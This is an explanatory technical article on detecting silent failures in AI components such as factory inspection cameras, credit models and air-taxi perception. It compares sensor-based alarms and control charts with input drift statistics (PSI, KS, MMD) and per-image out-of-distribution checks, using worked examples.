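# Detecting failures in AI components with metrics on inputs, outputs and metaparameters

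## What it means to detect a failure in an AI component

An AI component is a part of a larger system, made up of a trained model and the code that feeds it inputs and uses its outputs. AI components are now used in inspection stations, credit checks, vehicles and chat services. They can fail without stopping, overheating or raising an error, so engineers have to infer failures from metrics computed while the components run.

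An AI component can fail without the machine reporting an error. On an assembly line, for example, a camera photographs each metal part under a lamp, and an image model labels the part "good" or "defective". Over some months the lamp dims with age, fine cracks no longer show in the photographs, and the model labels some cracked parts "good". The conveyor still moves at its usual speed, the camera delivers images of the right size, and the software returns a valid label on time. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini et al., 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, uses the term silent failure for cases like this, in which a system stays available and returns technically valid answers while their quality falls.

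### Faults, failures and risk conditions

*A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) defines a failure, following earlier work, as "an incident that occurs when the delivered service deviates from the correct service". On the line, a failure occurs each time the model labels a cracked part "good". The fault is the cause, here the aged lamp. A fault can exist for weeks without producing a failure, and the lamp would have done no harm if every part in those weeks had been sound.

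A failure mode is one way a component can fail. The camera station has at least two, since it can pass a cracked part or reject a sound one. Real failure modes are often narrower. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (Ünal, Okasha and colleagues, 2026) describes an inspection cell on a working kitchen-appliance line at the Silverline factory in Turkey. Glare and shadows from the factory lighting had degraded the cell's defect detector. After the team corrected the lighting and added training images, the detector reached about 85% accuracy. Most of the remaining errors occurred on white hoods, where it flagged the control panel's backlit button icons as surface defects.

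A risk condition is a measurable state in which failure is more likely, or more harmful, than in normal operation. In the example, the risk condition is dim photographs. MVTec AD 2, a public collection of images for testing inspection models, shows industrial objects under several kinds of lighting, including underexposure. *SuperAD* (2025) reports that one method's score for locating defects fell by 51.1% when the test images mixed those kinds of lighting. The losses were much smaller in *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026), where one version of an inspection model lost 5.07 points of its score for telling sound objects from defective ones under one altered lighting, and only 0.24 points under another. Those two figures are imprecise because they come from a single training run and a handful of sound images per comparison. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) compared six methods on photographs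 with real changes of lighting, background or camera angle, and found losses from 1.6 to 11.5 points. Dim light makes failure more likely by an amount that depends on the model and on the change in lighting, and many parts photographed under the weak lamp will still get the right label.

### Detecting a failure and flagging a condition

A metric is a number computed from a component's inputs, outputs, internal values or metaparameters (settings, explained below). A monitor is a metric with a rule that turns its value into a warning or an action at run time. *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) describes two purposes for monitors. They detect when the component has deviated from its expected behaviour, and they detect precursors, which are signs that a failure may be coming.

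Their industrial case, which resembles the assembly-line example, is a model that classifies photographs of welds on rear-axle parts at a Renault plant. Tests showed that the model's score drops sharply when image brightness falls outside a certain range, so the developers built a monitor that raises an alarm outside that range. LNE, a French testing and certification body, tested the monitor on 11,000 images. It caught 99% of the images that were clearly too dark, and 79% of its darkness alarms were correct. An alarm counted as correct if the image was degraded, whether or not the model had classified the weld correctly. The 99% therefore doesn't measure what share of misclassified welds the monitor would catch.

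Flagging a condition can give an earlier warning than detecting the failure itself. A brightness alarm on the assembly line can sound before the model passes its first cracked part, but it will also sound for some images that the model would have handled correctly. Detecting a failure requires evidence about the part, such as a leak when a later station tests a "good" part under pressure. By then the model has already failed, though the factory may still catch the part before it ships.

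A monitor is seldom meant to catch a single wrong label. A model with 99% accuracy mislabels about one image in a hundred even when it is working normally. Kaakai and Raffi argue that one such error does not lead directly to a dangerous event in a well-designed industrial system, because its engineers have removed single points of failure. They worry more about persistent failure, in which the model keeps making errors for long enough that a second fault elsewhere could coincide with them. The aged lamp causes this kind of failure because it dims every photograph until someone replaces it. The argument applies only to systems without single points of failure. If no later station checks the parts, one missed crack is enough to send a cracked part to a customer.

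### Where a metric can attach

The most obvious place to look for a failure is the input. Software can compute the average brightness of each photograph, which falls as the lamp ages. This doesn't require knowing which parts are cracked.

One output metric is the number of parts the station labels "defective" each day. Suppose the line makes 10,000 parts a day and 100 of them have cracks. The model catches 95 of these with a fresh lamp and 60 with the aged lamp. Ignoring false rejects, the daily count falls from 95 to 60. The drop is clear, but a supervisor could just as well conclude that the foundry has improved. A monitor can also use the model's confidence in each label. The Silverline cell flags low-confidence predictions before the software translates them into robot commands.

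Metaparameters, also called hyperparameters, are values that people or a tuning procedure set and that the model does not learn from data in ordinary training. One example is the camera station's decision threshold, the score above which the software calls a part defective. If a technician raises it from 0.5 to 0.8 to stop a spell of false rejects and forgets to put it back, the station will pass more cracked parts even when the lighting is good. The corresponding metric is the difference between the current threshold and the approved one. This metric is exact, unlike most in this field, but a difference of zero does not prove that the approved value still suits the photographs. Comparing the running configuration with the approved one can also expose some of the deployment faults that Yu and colleagues list, such as an outdated model or a wrong file path.

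A fourth source is the internal values that a neural network computes as it turns the photograph into a label. Engineers often group these with the outputs because they exist only once the model has begun to process an input. A monitor may not have access to them. Kaakai and Raffi's general design includes probes for internal states, but in the Renault case the monitor treated the model as a black box and had access only to its inputs and outputs.

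### Why correct answers are usually missing

The most direct metric would be the share of wrong labels. Computing it requires the ground truth, the correct answer for each input, which here is whether the part really has a crack. In normal operation nobody knows this, because the factory installed the camera so that people would not have to examine every part.

Some evidence of failure arrives late. For example, a customer might return a broken part after six weeks, when the production line has already made several hundred thousand more. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the time between a decision and its known outcome the blind period. In card fraud it lasts days or weeks, until customers report payments they did not make, and in clinical use it can last months or years.

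The answers that arrive early tend to cover some kinds of error better than others. At Silverline an operator checks every region that the detector flags, which soon reveals the false alarms. Nothing prompts the operator to look for a defect that the detector misses, and eye tracking showed that operators looked at the product 82% less often with the cell in operation. The factory therefore learns least about missed defects, which are the failure that an ageing lamp produces. An inspector could re-examine parts at random, but misses are rare. In the example, the detector lets through 40 cracked parts in 10,000 with the aged lamp, so the inspector would have to examine 250 parts, on average, to find one, or 2,000 with the fresh lamp.

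The same difficulty is worse in automated driving. *Meets Expectations* (Borth, Tiemann and Barbini, 2026) gives the example of a stretch of road where engineers expect a vehicle to meet 8 to 10 pedestrians and its camera system detects 4. The system may have degraded, something may have hidden the other people, or fewer people may have been out that day. As a partial solution, the paper proposes that once the camera system has detected a pedestrian at 10 metres, software can check in hindsight whether the system should already have detected the same person at 20.

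Most monitoring relies on indirect metrics because the correct answers are unavailable. Naveed and colleagues distinguish the target property, which people care about, from its proxy, which they can measure. Monitoring can detect a shift in the mix of labels without the correct answers, but the shift does not establish that the model has become less accurate, as the supervisor's count of rejects illustrates.

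A proxy cannot detect some failures. Suppose the factory tightens its quality standard, so that a shallow scratch that used to pass now counts as a defect. The photographs look the same and the model labels them the same way, but more of the labels are wrong. Solozobov tested this kind of failure by adding artificial drift, meaning change over time, to a set of about 590,000 card transactions. His combined proxy monitor detected the drift in every trial where the inputs changed, but detected nothing when only the relation between inputs and correct outcomes changed. A better statistic would not help, because the monitor receives the same data before and after the change.

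### Testing the model, watching the model, watching the machine

Before release, engineers can collect photographs, pay inspectors to mark the cracks, and compute the share of wrong labels directly. This test covers the lamp only as it was when the photographs were taken. No test can cover every situation that a component will meet, so *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) describes monitoring as an extension of testing into the period of use. Monitoring also depends on testing; for example, the brightness limits in the Renault monitor came from tests on altered images, which showed the developers where the model's score collapsed.

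Most monitors have themselves had little testing. Of the 78 approaches and tools that Naveed and colleagues examined in their 2026 review, 45 had no formal evaluation, 24 had been evaluated offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine had been evaluated in live production. For most monitors, any estimate of how many real failures they would catch in production is therefore an extrapolation.

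Monitoring an AI component is also different from using AI to monitor a machine. A factory may do both. In predictive maintenance, a model analyses a motor's vibration and warns that a bearing is wearing out, whereas on the inspection line the model itself is monitored. Borth and colleagues include in a model's health how well its capabilities fit the task and the surroundings, so its health can decline without a breakdown. For example, a scratched lens lowers the rate at which a vehicle's camera system detects pedestrians, even if the system keeps running. If unicycles appear on the roads and the training data contained none, the model is out of date although nothing has worn out.

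These two cases call for different repairs, so Borth and colleagues trace the flow of information backwards from a low detection rate. If poor image quality explains the low rate, the lens or the electronics need attention and the model is probably sound. If the images were good enough, the model or its training data is suspect. On the assembly line, dim photographs suggest a problem with the lamp. If complaints rise while the photographs stay bright, the problem is probably in the model or the threshold.

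### Failure mode and effects analysis

Manufacturers already use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to think through failures in advance. On a worksheet, a team lists the ways a component can fail, with the causes and effects of each, and rates each failure mode for severity, occurrence and detection, commonly from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the consequences would be, and occurrence is how often the failure is likely to happen. Detection is how well the existing checks would catch the failure, with a high number meaning that it is hard to detect. For the failure mode "passes a cracked part in dim light", a team with no brightness metric would have to rate detection near 10. Adding a brightness alarm would lower that rating without changing the severity.

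TAI-PRM, a manufacturing risk-management framework from a European research project, applies this worksheet to AI components and pairs the failure modes with metrics for detecting them. The failure modes include both wrong predictions and breaches of requirements such as privacy, transparency and human oversight.

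## How sensors and warning devices detect failures in manufacturing

Sensors and warning devices detect failures in ordinary machines, as metrics do for AI components in TAI-PRM. Engineers have refined these devices for more than a century, and metrics have some of their useful properties but lack others.

### From a physical quantity to a stop

Suppose a steel tank stores compressed air for the clamps on an assembly line. The tank can burst if the pressure climbs too high, so a sensor measures the pressure. The sensor contains a thin diaphragm that bends under pressure, and its electronics convert the bending into an electric current. A controller compares this current with two limits. At 10 bar, it sounds an alarm, and an operator looks for the cause. At 11 bar, an interlock, a device that blocks an action while conditions are unsafe, automatically cuts the power to the compressor. If both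 fail, a relief valve opens at 12 bar without electricity or software, because the air pushes harder than the spring that holds the valve shut.

This chain works because a known physical law relates pressure to harm. In a thin-walled cylinder, the stress in the wall equals the pressure times the radius divided by the wall thickness. For example, a tank might have a radius of 0.4 metres and a wall 5 millimetres thick, made of steel that deforms permanently at 250 megapascals. An engineer who allows half that stress gets a maximum pressure of 125 × 0.005 ÷ 0.4, or about 1.56 megapascals (15.6 bar). Settings of 10, 11 and 12 bar leave a margin for corrosion, poor welds and sensor error. Engineers can do this calculation before a tank is built, without records of burst tanks.

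The sensor is also independent of the machine. If the compressor's own software hangs, the sensor still measures the pressure. Where a failure would be serious, engineers give the interlock its own sensor, so that one faulty device can't give a false reading to both the normal controls and the emergency stop. A technician can calibrate either sensor while the tank is working normally, by connecting it to a reference gauge and comparing their readings at several pressures.

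Engineers also design the wiring so that the controller can detect a break. Many industrial sensors send a current between 4 and 20 milliamperes. On this tank, 4 milliamperes stands for zero pressure and 20 for 16 bar, so the normal 8 bar gives 12 milliamperes, and the alarm sounds at 14. A broken wire carries no current, and no pressure produces that reading, so the controller treats it as a fault. If zero current stood for zero pressure, a broken wire would look like an empty tank. Similarly, the interlock lets the compressor run only while current flows through the stop circuit, so a cut wire or a blown fuse stops it. Engineers call a design fail-safe when its own faults lead to the safe state, though such a design occasionally stops equipment unnecessarily.

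Fail-safe wiring protects only against the faults its designers foresaw. If dirt plugs the opening between the tank and the sensor, the trapped air may hold the reading at a plausible 12 milliamperes while the pressure in the tank rises. Physical sensors can fail silently too, so factories test them on a schedule.

### Control charts and small shifts

A fixed limit suits a danger that begins at a known value. Many production faults begin as a small change well within such a limit, for example when a drill wears and its holes become slightly narrower. Factories detect these faults with control charts, which the American engineer Walter Shewhart introduced in the 1920s. An operator plots each measurement on a chart with two limits, usually three standard deviations above and below the process's normal mean. These limits are based on the process's ordinary variation, not on the value at which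 harm begins. A point outside them is evidence that something has changed, though the parts may still be good. In this respect, a metric on an AI component is more like a control chart than like the pressure alarm.

Statisticians judge a control chart by its average run length, the average number of points until it signals. While the process is running properly, every signal is a false alarm, so a longer run is better. If the measurements follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, 0.27% of them fall by chance outside limits set three standard deviations (three sigma) from the mean, which gives one false alarm in about 370 points. If the mean rises by one sigma, the upper limit is only two sigma away, and each point has a 2.28% chance of crossing a limit. The chart then takes 44 points on average to signal, and about one such shift in ten would still be undetected after 100 points.

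The chart is slow because it judges each point alone and ignores a long series of slightly high values. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds them up. The operator first converts each measurement into y, its distance from the normal mean in standard deviations, and then updates a running total:

new sum = max(0, old sum + y − k)

The chart signals when the sum exceeds a limit h. Subtracting the allowance k at each step keeps the sum low during normal operation. A second sum detects downward shifts in the same way. *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lectures (Bourazas, 2026), gives half the size of the shift to be detected as the best choice of k, so the usual default of 0.5 targets a shift of one sigma.

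An online textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, works through an example with 15 random values, a normal mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. After the seventh value the mean rises by about 1.3 standard deviations, but every value stays between 35 and 65, so the ordinary chart never signals. The upper sum is 0.14 after the seventh value, then climbs to 1.59, 2.99, 4.35, 4.98 and 5.91. With h set at 5, the upper sum triggers a signal at the twelfth value, the fifth after the change.

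The same chapter gives average run lengths for both charts, with k = 0.5 and h = 5 for the CUSUM:

| Shift in the mean | Three-sigma chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 points | 465 points |
| 0.5 sigma | 155 | 38 |
| 1 sigma | 44 | 10 |
| 2 sigma | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 sigma | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM catches a one-sigma shift about four times as fast and raises fewer false alarms. It is slightly slower for large shifts, so factories often run both charts together. All these figures assume single measurements, an exactly known mean and standard deviation, and a sudden shift that persists. They also assume that the data are normally distributed and independent, according to *Statistical Process Control* (Knoth, 2024), the manual for the software that produced the CUSUM column.

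A factory can chart the brightness of the photographs taken at its camera station. At 10,000 parts a day, a three-sigma chart of every photograph would raise about 27 false alarms daily. Charting one average per hour instead reduces this to about one false alarm in 15 days of continuous running. The hourly chart takes 44 hours to catch dimming by one standard deviation of the hourly averages, and a CUSUM chart takes 10. These estimates are optimistic because they treat photographs as independent, although neighbouring ones share the same lamp and often the same batch of metal. Jourdan (2024), in *Addressing Concept Drift in Machine Learning-Based Monitoring of Manufacturing Processes*, found that standard statistical tests raise false alarms on factory data for the same reason.

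### Alarm floods

An alarm is useful only if someone can respond to it. On Sunday 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales and the cracking plant it supplied. Lightning started a fire in one unit, and that morning operators shut down every unit of the cracking plant except the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products and which they tried to keep running. According to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the official summary from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, pumps kept forcing flammable liquid into a vessel whose outlet valve had shut, while the control system showed the valve as open. The vessel filled, and the liquid escaped through the pressure relief system into the flare line, which could not handle it. A pipe failed and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded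 about five hours after the trouble began. The last fires went out on Tuesday evening.

In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms, or one every two to three seconds, according to the full 1997 investigation report by the regulator, HSE. It lists the excessive number of alarms among the causes, along with screens that gave no overview of the process. Many of the plant's sensors were working, but its operators could not pick out the alarms that mattered.

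The shut valve was a different kind of failure because its indicator was wrong, so watching the indicator more closely would not have helped. Operators can detect such a fault by comparing measurements that ought to agree, such as the flow into a vessel, the flow out of it and the level inside.

Industry responded to alarm floods with standards. EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of equipment users, appeared in 1999, followed by the American standard ISA-18.2 and the international standard IEC 62682. EEMUA 191 recommends no more than about one alarm per operator every ten minutes in steady operation. ISA-18.2 defines a flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes. The Milford Haven alarms came at about twelve times the flood threshold, even when divided between two people.

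These standards reserve the word alarm for a signal that requires a timely response from the operator. For each alarm, a team writes down the cause, the consequence of ignoring it, the right response and the time available. If no response exists, the team removes the alarm or turns it into a logged message. If the operator would have too little time, the plant needs an interlock. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) draws similar lessons from Milford Haven, calling for a documented response to each alarm and few enough alarms for one operator to monitor. It also calls for a new critical alarm for high liquid level in the drum that protects the flare, so a shorter list of alarms can still lack one that the plant needs.

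Monitoring AI components can add to operators' alarm load. If a factory had 40 AI components and charted ten metrics for each, plotting one point a minute on every chart with three-sigma limits, it would get about 65 false alarms an hour. That is enough for an alarm flood if they all go to one operator.

### Comparing a sensor with a metric

The table compares the pressure sensor with a brightness metric and other metrics at the camera station.

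| Property | Pressure sensor on the tank | Metric on the AI component | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to harm | A formula connects pressure with stress in the wall | Dim images make wrong labels more likely, by an amount that varies with the model | No |
| Source of the limit | Calculation from the material and dimensions | Tests on one version of the model, or past data | Only through testing |
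| Independence | A separate device | Often the same image and the same computer as the model | If engineers add separate hardware |
| Calibration | Comparison with a reference gauge | Possible for brightness; a check on missed cracks needs parts of known condition | In part |
| Repeatability | Nearly the same reading at the same pressure | Exact for a fixed calculation, uncertain for some model outputs | Usually |
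| Visible breakdown | A broken wire gives an impossible reading | Software can treat missing data as an alarm, but a plausible wrong value passes | For missing data |
| Detection of small shifts | Control chart | Control chart, if the points are nearly independent | Yes |
| Automatic response | The interlock stops the compressor | Software diverts the part or stops the line | Yes |

The same procedures work well for AI components. A factory can chart a metric, assign a response to each alarm and let software stop the conveyor. Alarm limits are harder to set, however, because the link between the metric and harm is less clear. Engineers can calculate when a steel wall will yield, but they have no formula for the brightness at which a neural network begins to miss cracks. They have to find that brightness by experiment, as the developers at Renault did, and a retrained model may need a different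 limit.

Designers can partly choose how independent a metric is of the model it monitors. A brightness metric computed from the photograph depends on the same camera as the model, so it stays normal if the camera's software freezes and keeps delivering the same good image. A light sensor beside the lamp would not depend on the camera, and a technician could calibrate it like any other instrument. It would detect the ageing lamp but not a dirty lens, so the two measurements complement each other.

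VDA's *Artificial Intelligence in Quality Management* (2026), a non-binding guide from the German automotive industry association, advises that an AI output such as a confidence score "is not a measured value". A factory therefore can't use the score to prove that an inspection station is capable, as it would use gauge readings. The guide also warns that a model can be 99% confident and still wrong. It recommends the procedure for inspections that only sort parts into good and bad, which is based on the station's decisions. For the camera station, that means showing it parts of known condition and counting how many it sorts correctly.

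A gauge must give repeatable readings of the same part, but an AI component can fail to do so for reasons unrelated to the part. HVM Catapult's *Trustworthy AI adoption* (2026), a set of case studies from a British network of manufacturing research centres, includes a model that estimates the thickness of battery electrodes from ultrasound. When the team ran the model repeatedly on identical inputs, the standard deviation of its estimates was about as large as their mean. The likely causes included a random step left over from training and small differences in how the processor did its arithmetic. The same model had passed a test of consistent behaviour under controlled conditions, so the fault probably lay in how the software ran it. Feeding the model the same stored input every hour would expose such a fault, much as a known weight is used to check a scale.

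The electrode model also failed badly when ultrasound data were missing. The broken-wire principle applies directly to this failure, because software can reject an empty or incomplete input before the model estimates a plausible thickness from it. The software can also require a regular signal from the monitor itself and raise an alarm if a crash stops that signal.

VDA describes another substitute for an independent sensor, using the example of a camera that identifies which variant of a metal strut a worker has installed. The station should accept the model's answer only if the strut appears at the expected position relative to a fixed feature, such as a screw. If the screw is missing from the image or far from its usual place, someone has probably moved the camera, and a person should check the part. The model can also classify several areas of the strut separately, and a person checks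 the part if the results disagree. These checks resemble the comparison of flows and levels in a refinery, but they are weaker because they all use one photograph, and a shadow across the strut could cause errors in several of them at once.

### Drift in factory models

Silent failures also occur in predictive maintenance. *Trustworthy Machine Learning Operations for Predictive Maintenance Solutions* (Fathi, Kleinert and van de Venn, 2024) reports that faults in a model tend to show up as lower productivity and not as traceable software errors. Between February and April 2022, Jourdan and colleagues interviewed 15 specialists who build or manage machine learning for industry, and 13 of them recognised changing conditions as a significant threat to models in use. The five sources of change they repeatedly named were faulty or drifting sensors, seasonal effects, new machine or product configurations,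 network and hardware problems, and changes in material. One interviewee was "surprised how many problems can only be revealed after deployment". The interviews show that drift is a familiar problem in industry, but they don't measure how often it goes undetected or how many bad parts result.

Published research does little to fill this gap. Most of the manufacturing studies that Jourdan reviewed used fixed datasets or laboratory set-ups, and many assumed that correct answers would be available after deployment. In one of his own experiments, he ran the same milling process twice, several months apart, with the same product, program and settings. The machine had aged in between, and that alone shifted the data enough to trigger a drift detector.

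Another problem in condition monitoring is that a drift detector can't distinguish a machine failure from a drifted sensor. Jourdan encountered this at a pigment manufacturer, where a model uses sensor data to detect tears in the mesh of a sieving machine. A torn mesh and a drifted sensor both change the data permanently, but the model should report a tear, whereas sensor drift is a reason to distrust the model. Data also varied strongly between production batches. Jourdan therefore gave up on detecting drift from the data and had the model retrained automatically. This is similar to replacing a part on a schedule because nobody can measure its wear. However, if the mesh is already torn when the new training data are collected, the model could learn to treat a torn mesh as normal.

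HVM Catapult's case studies show how much performance can drop when conditions change. A detector that checks bolts in aerospace and defence assemblies lost 83% of its performance in bright lighting and 98% on images of normal sharpness. The second figure suggests that the training images were unusual. The documentation did not give the range of lighting in which the detector works, so nobody could have set a sensible limit for a brightness alarm. The evaluators judged the system unsafe for production. In another case, a model that inspects woven composite fabric separated sound from defective images well, scoring 96% on a scale where guessing gives 50%, but it performed very poorly on new, acceptable fabric, so a routine change of material could have caused mass false rejects. Both results come from tests before deployment, not from drift in a running factory.

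### What the industry asks before approval

VDA's guide turns some of these concerns into questions that a company should answer before it uses AI in quality management. It does not cover AI that controls vehicle functions. A team first rates the project from class 1 (low risk) to class 3 (high risk) in seven areas: AI regulation, data protection, bias, transparency, financial risk, reputation and the product's relevance to safety. The highest class applies to the whole project. If an image model's important decisions are largely untraceable, its transparency rating puts the project in class 3, even if the model inspects a harmless part.

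The class determines which requirements apply. Every project needs an operating plan that covers monitoring, escalation and the conditions for returning to an earlier version. From class 2 upwards, VDA also asks for robustness tests, checks on how well the model's confidence reflects its uncertainty, and monitoring of data and the running software. The company should check whether inputs still fall within the expected distribution. VDA requires monitoring of the model's quality only in class 3, although it recommends that teams also consider the requirements of higher classes. A class 2 station could therefore meet every requirement without anyone tracking how often its model is wrong.

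Where monitoring applies, the company must define metrics, target values and corrective measures. VDA does not supply the target values. An unmet requirement does not automatically block approval. The company may accept the remaining risk or reduce it by other means if it documents its reasons.

A station may also need to be approved again after later changes. In VDA's example of optical inspection, a company must record every change to the model or to the logic that evaluates its output, and must prove the station's capability again if the change affects the inspection result. The company must review changes to the camera, the inspected object or outside influences case by case. Under these rules, the technician who raised the camera station's threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 would have had to record the change and test the station again on parts of known condition before production continued.

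## Metrics on inputs

VDA's rules on renewed approval cover deliberate changes. An ageing lamp or a new supplier can change a model's inputs without anyone modifying the station, so engineers also check the inputs while the component runs.

### Format, range and missing values

The simplest rules reject an input that can't be right. At the camera station, software can check that each photograph has the expected width and height, arrived within the last second, is not entirely black and differs from the one before it. For a credit model, it can check that the applicant's age is a number between 18 and 110 and that the income field is not empty. In their 2025 review, Naveed and colleagues trace many bad inputs to missing constraints like these and to bugs in the software that collects and prepares the data.

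A single violation is enough to raise an alarm, and the broken rule usually indicates the cause. Software can also count violations. If the share of applications with an empty income field jumps from 2% to 30% overnight, somebody has probably changed a form or a database.

Missing values are harder to catch when software replaces them with ordinary-looking numbers. Some public traffic datasets record missing speeds as zero. A rule that accepts speeds from 0 to 100 miles per hour lets these zeros through, and a model could treat a broken sensor as a traffic jam. *Severe but Harmless* (Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye, 2026), a study of traffic forecasting, therefore excludes all zero readings when scoring forecasts.

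Range rules also miss some changes of unit. If a road sensor switches from miles to kilometres per hour, a reading of 50 becomes 80, and both are plausible speeds. An engineer would notice the switch only by comparing many new readings with old ones.

### Checking the operating conditions

An input can pass every format rule and still come from conditions that the component was not built for. The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions under which a component is meant to work. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) defines an ODD for a model that detects people on the landing pad of an air taxi. The aircraft may fly at up to 100 metres and 15 metres per second, but the model's ODD covers only heights of 20 to 50 metres above the ground and speeds of at most 10 metres per second.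 The camera must also be within 10 degrees of vertical, and the aircraft must be over a marked part of one airfield. A person covers fewer pixels from higher up, and the image may blur at higher speed. The limits are based on the available training images and engineering judgement.

Most of these conditions are hard to measure from a photograph, so the monitor uses other sensors. Satellite navigation gives height above a mathematical model of the Earth's surface. To get height above the ground, the software looks up the terrain's elevation on a map and subtracts it.

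To test the effect, Torens and colleagues photographed mannequins from a drone on twelve flights, six of which broke at least one limit. They marked the mannequins by hand in 587 of the photographs. Across all of these, the model found 51% of the mannequins, and 74% of its detections were correct. In the photographs taken within the limits, these figures were 87% and 96%. The size of this improvement depends on how many flights that broke a limit were included. Even within the limits, the model missed about one mannequin in eight, so the ODD check could not make a landing safe by itself.

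Limits can also depend on each other, according to the definition that Torens and colleagues take from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency. For example, a component might tolerate a speed of 10 metres per second at a height of 50 metres but only 5 metres per second at 20 metres, because flying lower makes the ground pass through the picture faster.

Engineers disagree on which quantities to limit. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes some who limit the state of the vehicle and its surroundings, and others who limit properties of the image, such as brightness. An input can meet the first kind of limit but not the second, for example when the vehicle is under a dark bridge in the daytime and the time of day is within limits but the image is too dark.

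### Comparing a batch with reference data

A gradual change in the inputs can stay within every limit for months. To detect it, software compares a batch of recent inputs, such as one day's photographs, with a reference set. The reference set usually comes from the training data or from a period when the model worked well.

Banks often use the population stability index (PSI) for this comparison, because they may have to wait a year to learn whether a borrower has defaulted. The software sorts the values into bins, computes the share of inputs in each bin for both sets, and adds up one term per bin:

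PSI = Σ (new share − reference share) × ln(new share ÷ reference share)

No term can be negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. Suppose that 50% of the reference photographs at the camera station are bright, 30% are medium and 20% are dark, and that after some months the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%.

| Bin | Reference share | New share | Difference | Logarithm of the ratio | Term |
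|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.511 | 0.102 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dark | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.693 | 0.139 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | | | 0.241 |

Whether 0.24 is large depends on the rule of thumb. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the customary limits to a 1994 book on credit scoring by Edward Lewis. Under these limits, a bank can do nothing if the value is below 0.10, should investigate if it is between 0.10 and 0.25, and may have to rebuild the model if it is above 0.25. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality metrics for medical AI, sets the limit for a significant change at 0.2. The value for the photographs in the example is above that limit and just below Lewis's upper limit.

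The formula fails if a bin is empty, because zero has no logarithm, and a nearly empty bin can dominate the total. According to *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025), this can cause false alarms. A related index, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, cannot exceed ln 2 (about 0.69), but it is less sensitive to real shifts.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic needs no bins. Let F(x) be the share of inputs with a value of x or less. The statistic is the largest gap between the two sets:

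D = max |F_new(x) − F_reference(x)|

In the example, 20% of the reference photographs and 40% of the new ones are dark, so D is at least 0.2. If each set contains 100 photographs, chance alone produces a D above 0.19 in about 5% of comparisons, so this shift would be barely significant at the 5% level.

Both statistics handle one number per input, but a shift can change how several numbers combine without changing the distribution of any one of them. For example, suppose that half the photographs show metal parts and are bright and sharp, while the other half show rubber parts and are dark and soft. In a new batch, half the photographs are bright and soft, and the other half are dark and sharp. The distributions of brightness and sharpness are the same as before, although every combination is new.

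The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect such a change because it compares whole inputs, each represented as a list of numbers. It starts from a measure of similarity between two inputs, commonly

k(x, y) = exp(−distance(x, y)² ÷ 2σ²)

This equals 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 for very different ones. The setting σ determines how quickly it falls. The software then averages the similarity over pairs of inputs:

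MMD² = mean k within the reference + mean k within the batch − 2 × mean k between the two

If both sets come from the same source, an input is on average as similar to those in the other set as to those in its own, and the MMD is close to zero. To find out how far from zero the MMD can be by chance, the software pools the two sets, splits the pool at random many times and recalculates the MMD for each split.

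A metric that combines many numbers can miss a change in one of them. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) shifted only the age column of a 14-column table about people and their incomes. A KS test detected shifts of up to 20 years on as many as 90% of the simulated days, while MMD with its default settings detected almost none.

### Checking one input at a time

A landing aircraft needs a decision about the current photograph and can't wait for a batch. Engineers therefore use out-of-distribution (OOD) checks, which flag a single input that is unlike the training data.

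Torens and colleagues built such a check from four simple image properties, which they chose after interviewing specialists in machine perception. Each lies between 0 and 1:

- Brightness is the average grey value of the pixels divided by 255, the maximum.
- Saturation, the average strength of the colours, can fall in haze.
- Entropy measures how varied the grey values are, and low contrast reduces it. If p(i) is the share of pixels with grey value i, the entropy is −Σ p(i) × log₂ p(i), divided by its maximum of 8.
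- Edges is the share of pixels where a filter finds a sharp change in grey value.

The software computes each property for every training image and fits a smooth curve, a beta distribution, to the results. It then flags a new photograph if any of its values lies so far out on the curve that the training data contained too few similar images. A stricter cut-off removes more of the images that the model would handle badly, but it also leaves the aircraft without a usable result more often.

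Checking each property alone can miss an odd combination, so the team also uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how properties vary together. If x is the list of values for a new image, μ the list of training averages and S the table of variances and covariances, then

distance² = (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)

If brightness and saturation have a correlation of 0.9 in the training images, a photograph two standard deviations above average in both has a Mahalanobis distance of about 2. A photograph two standard deviations above average in brightness and two below in saturation has a distance of about 9, although a three-sigma limit on each value alone would not flag it.

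For the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to simulate a faulty sensor. The flight kept to the limits on height, speed and camera angle, so checking only these conditions would have missed the fault. Brightness, saturation and entropy were also much the same as on the other flights. Only the edges metric differed clearly. It was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 without it, so any limit between those values would have separated the two groups. However, the test covered only one kind of blur over one airfield, and a smooth surface photographed through a clean lens could also have few edges.

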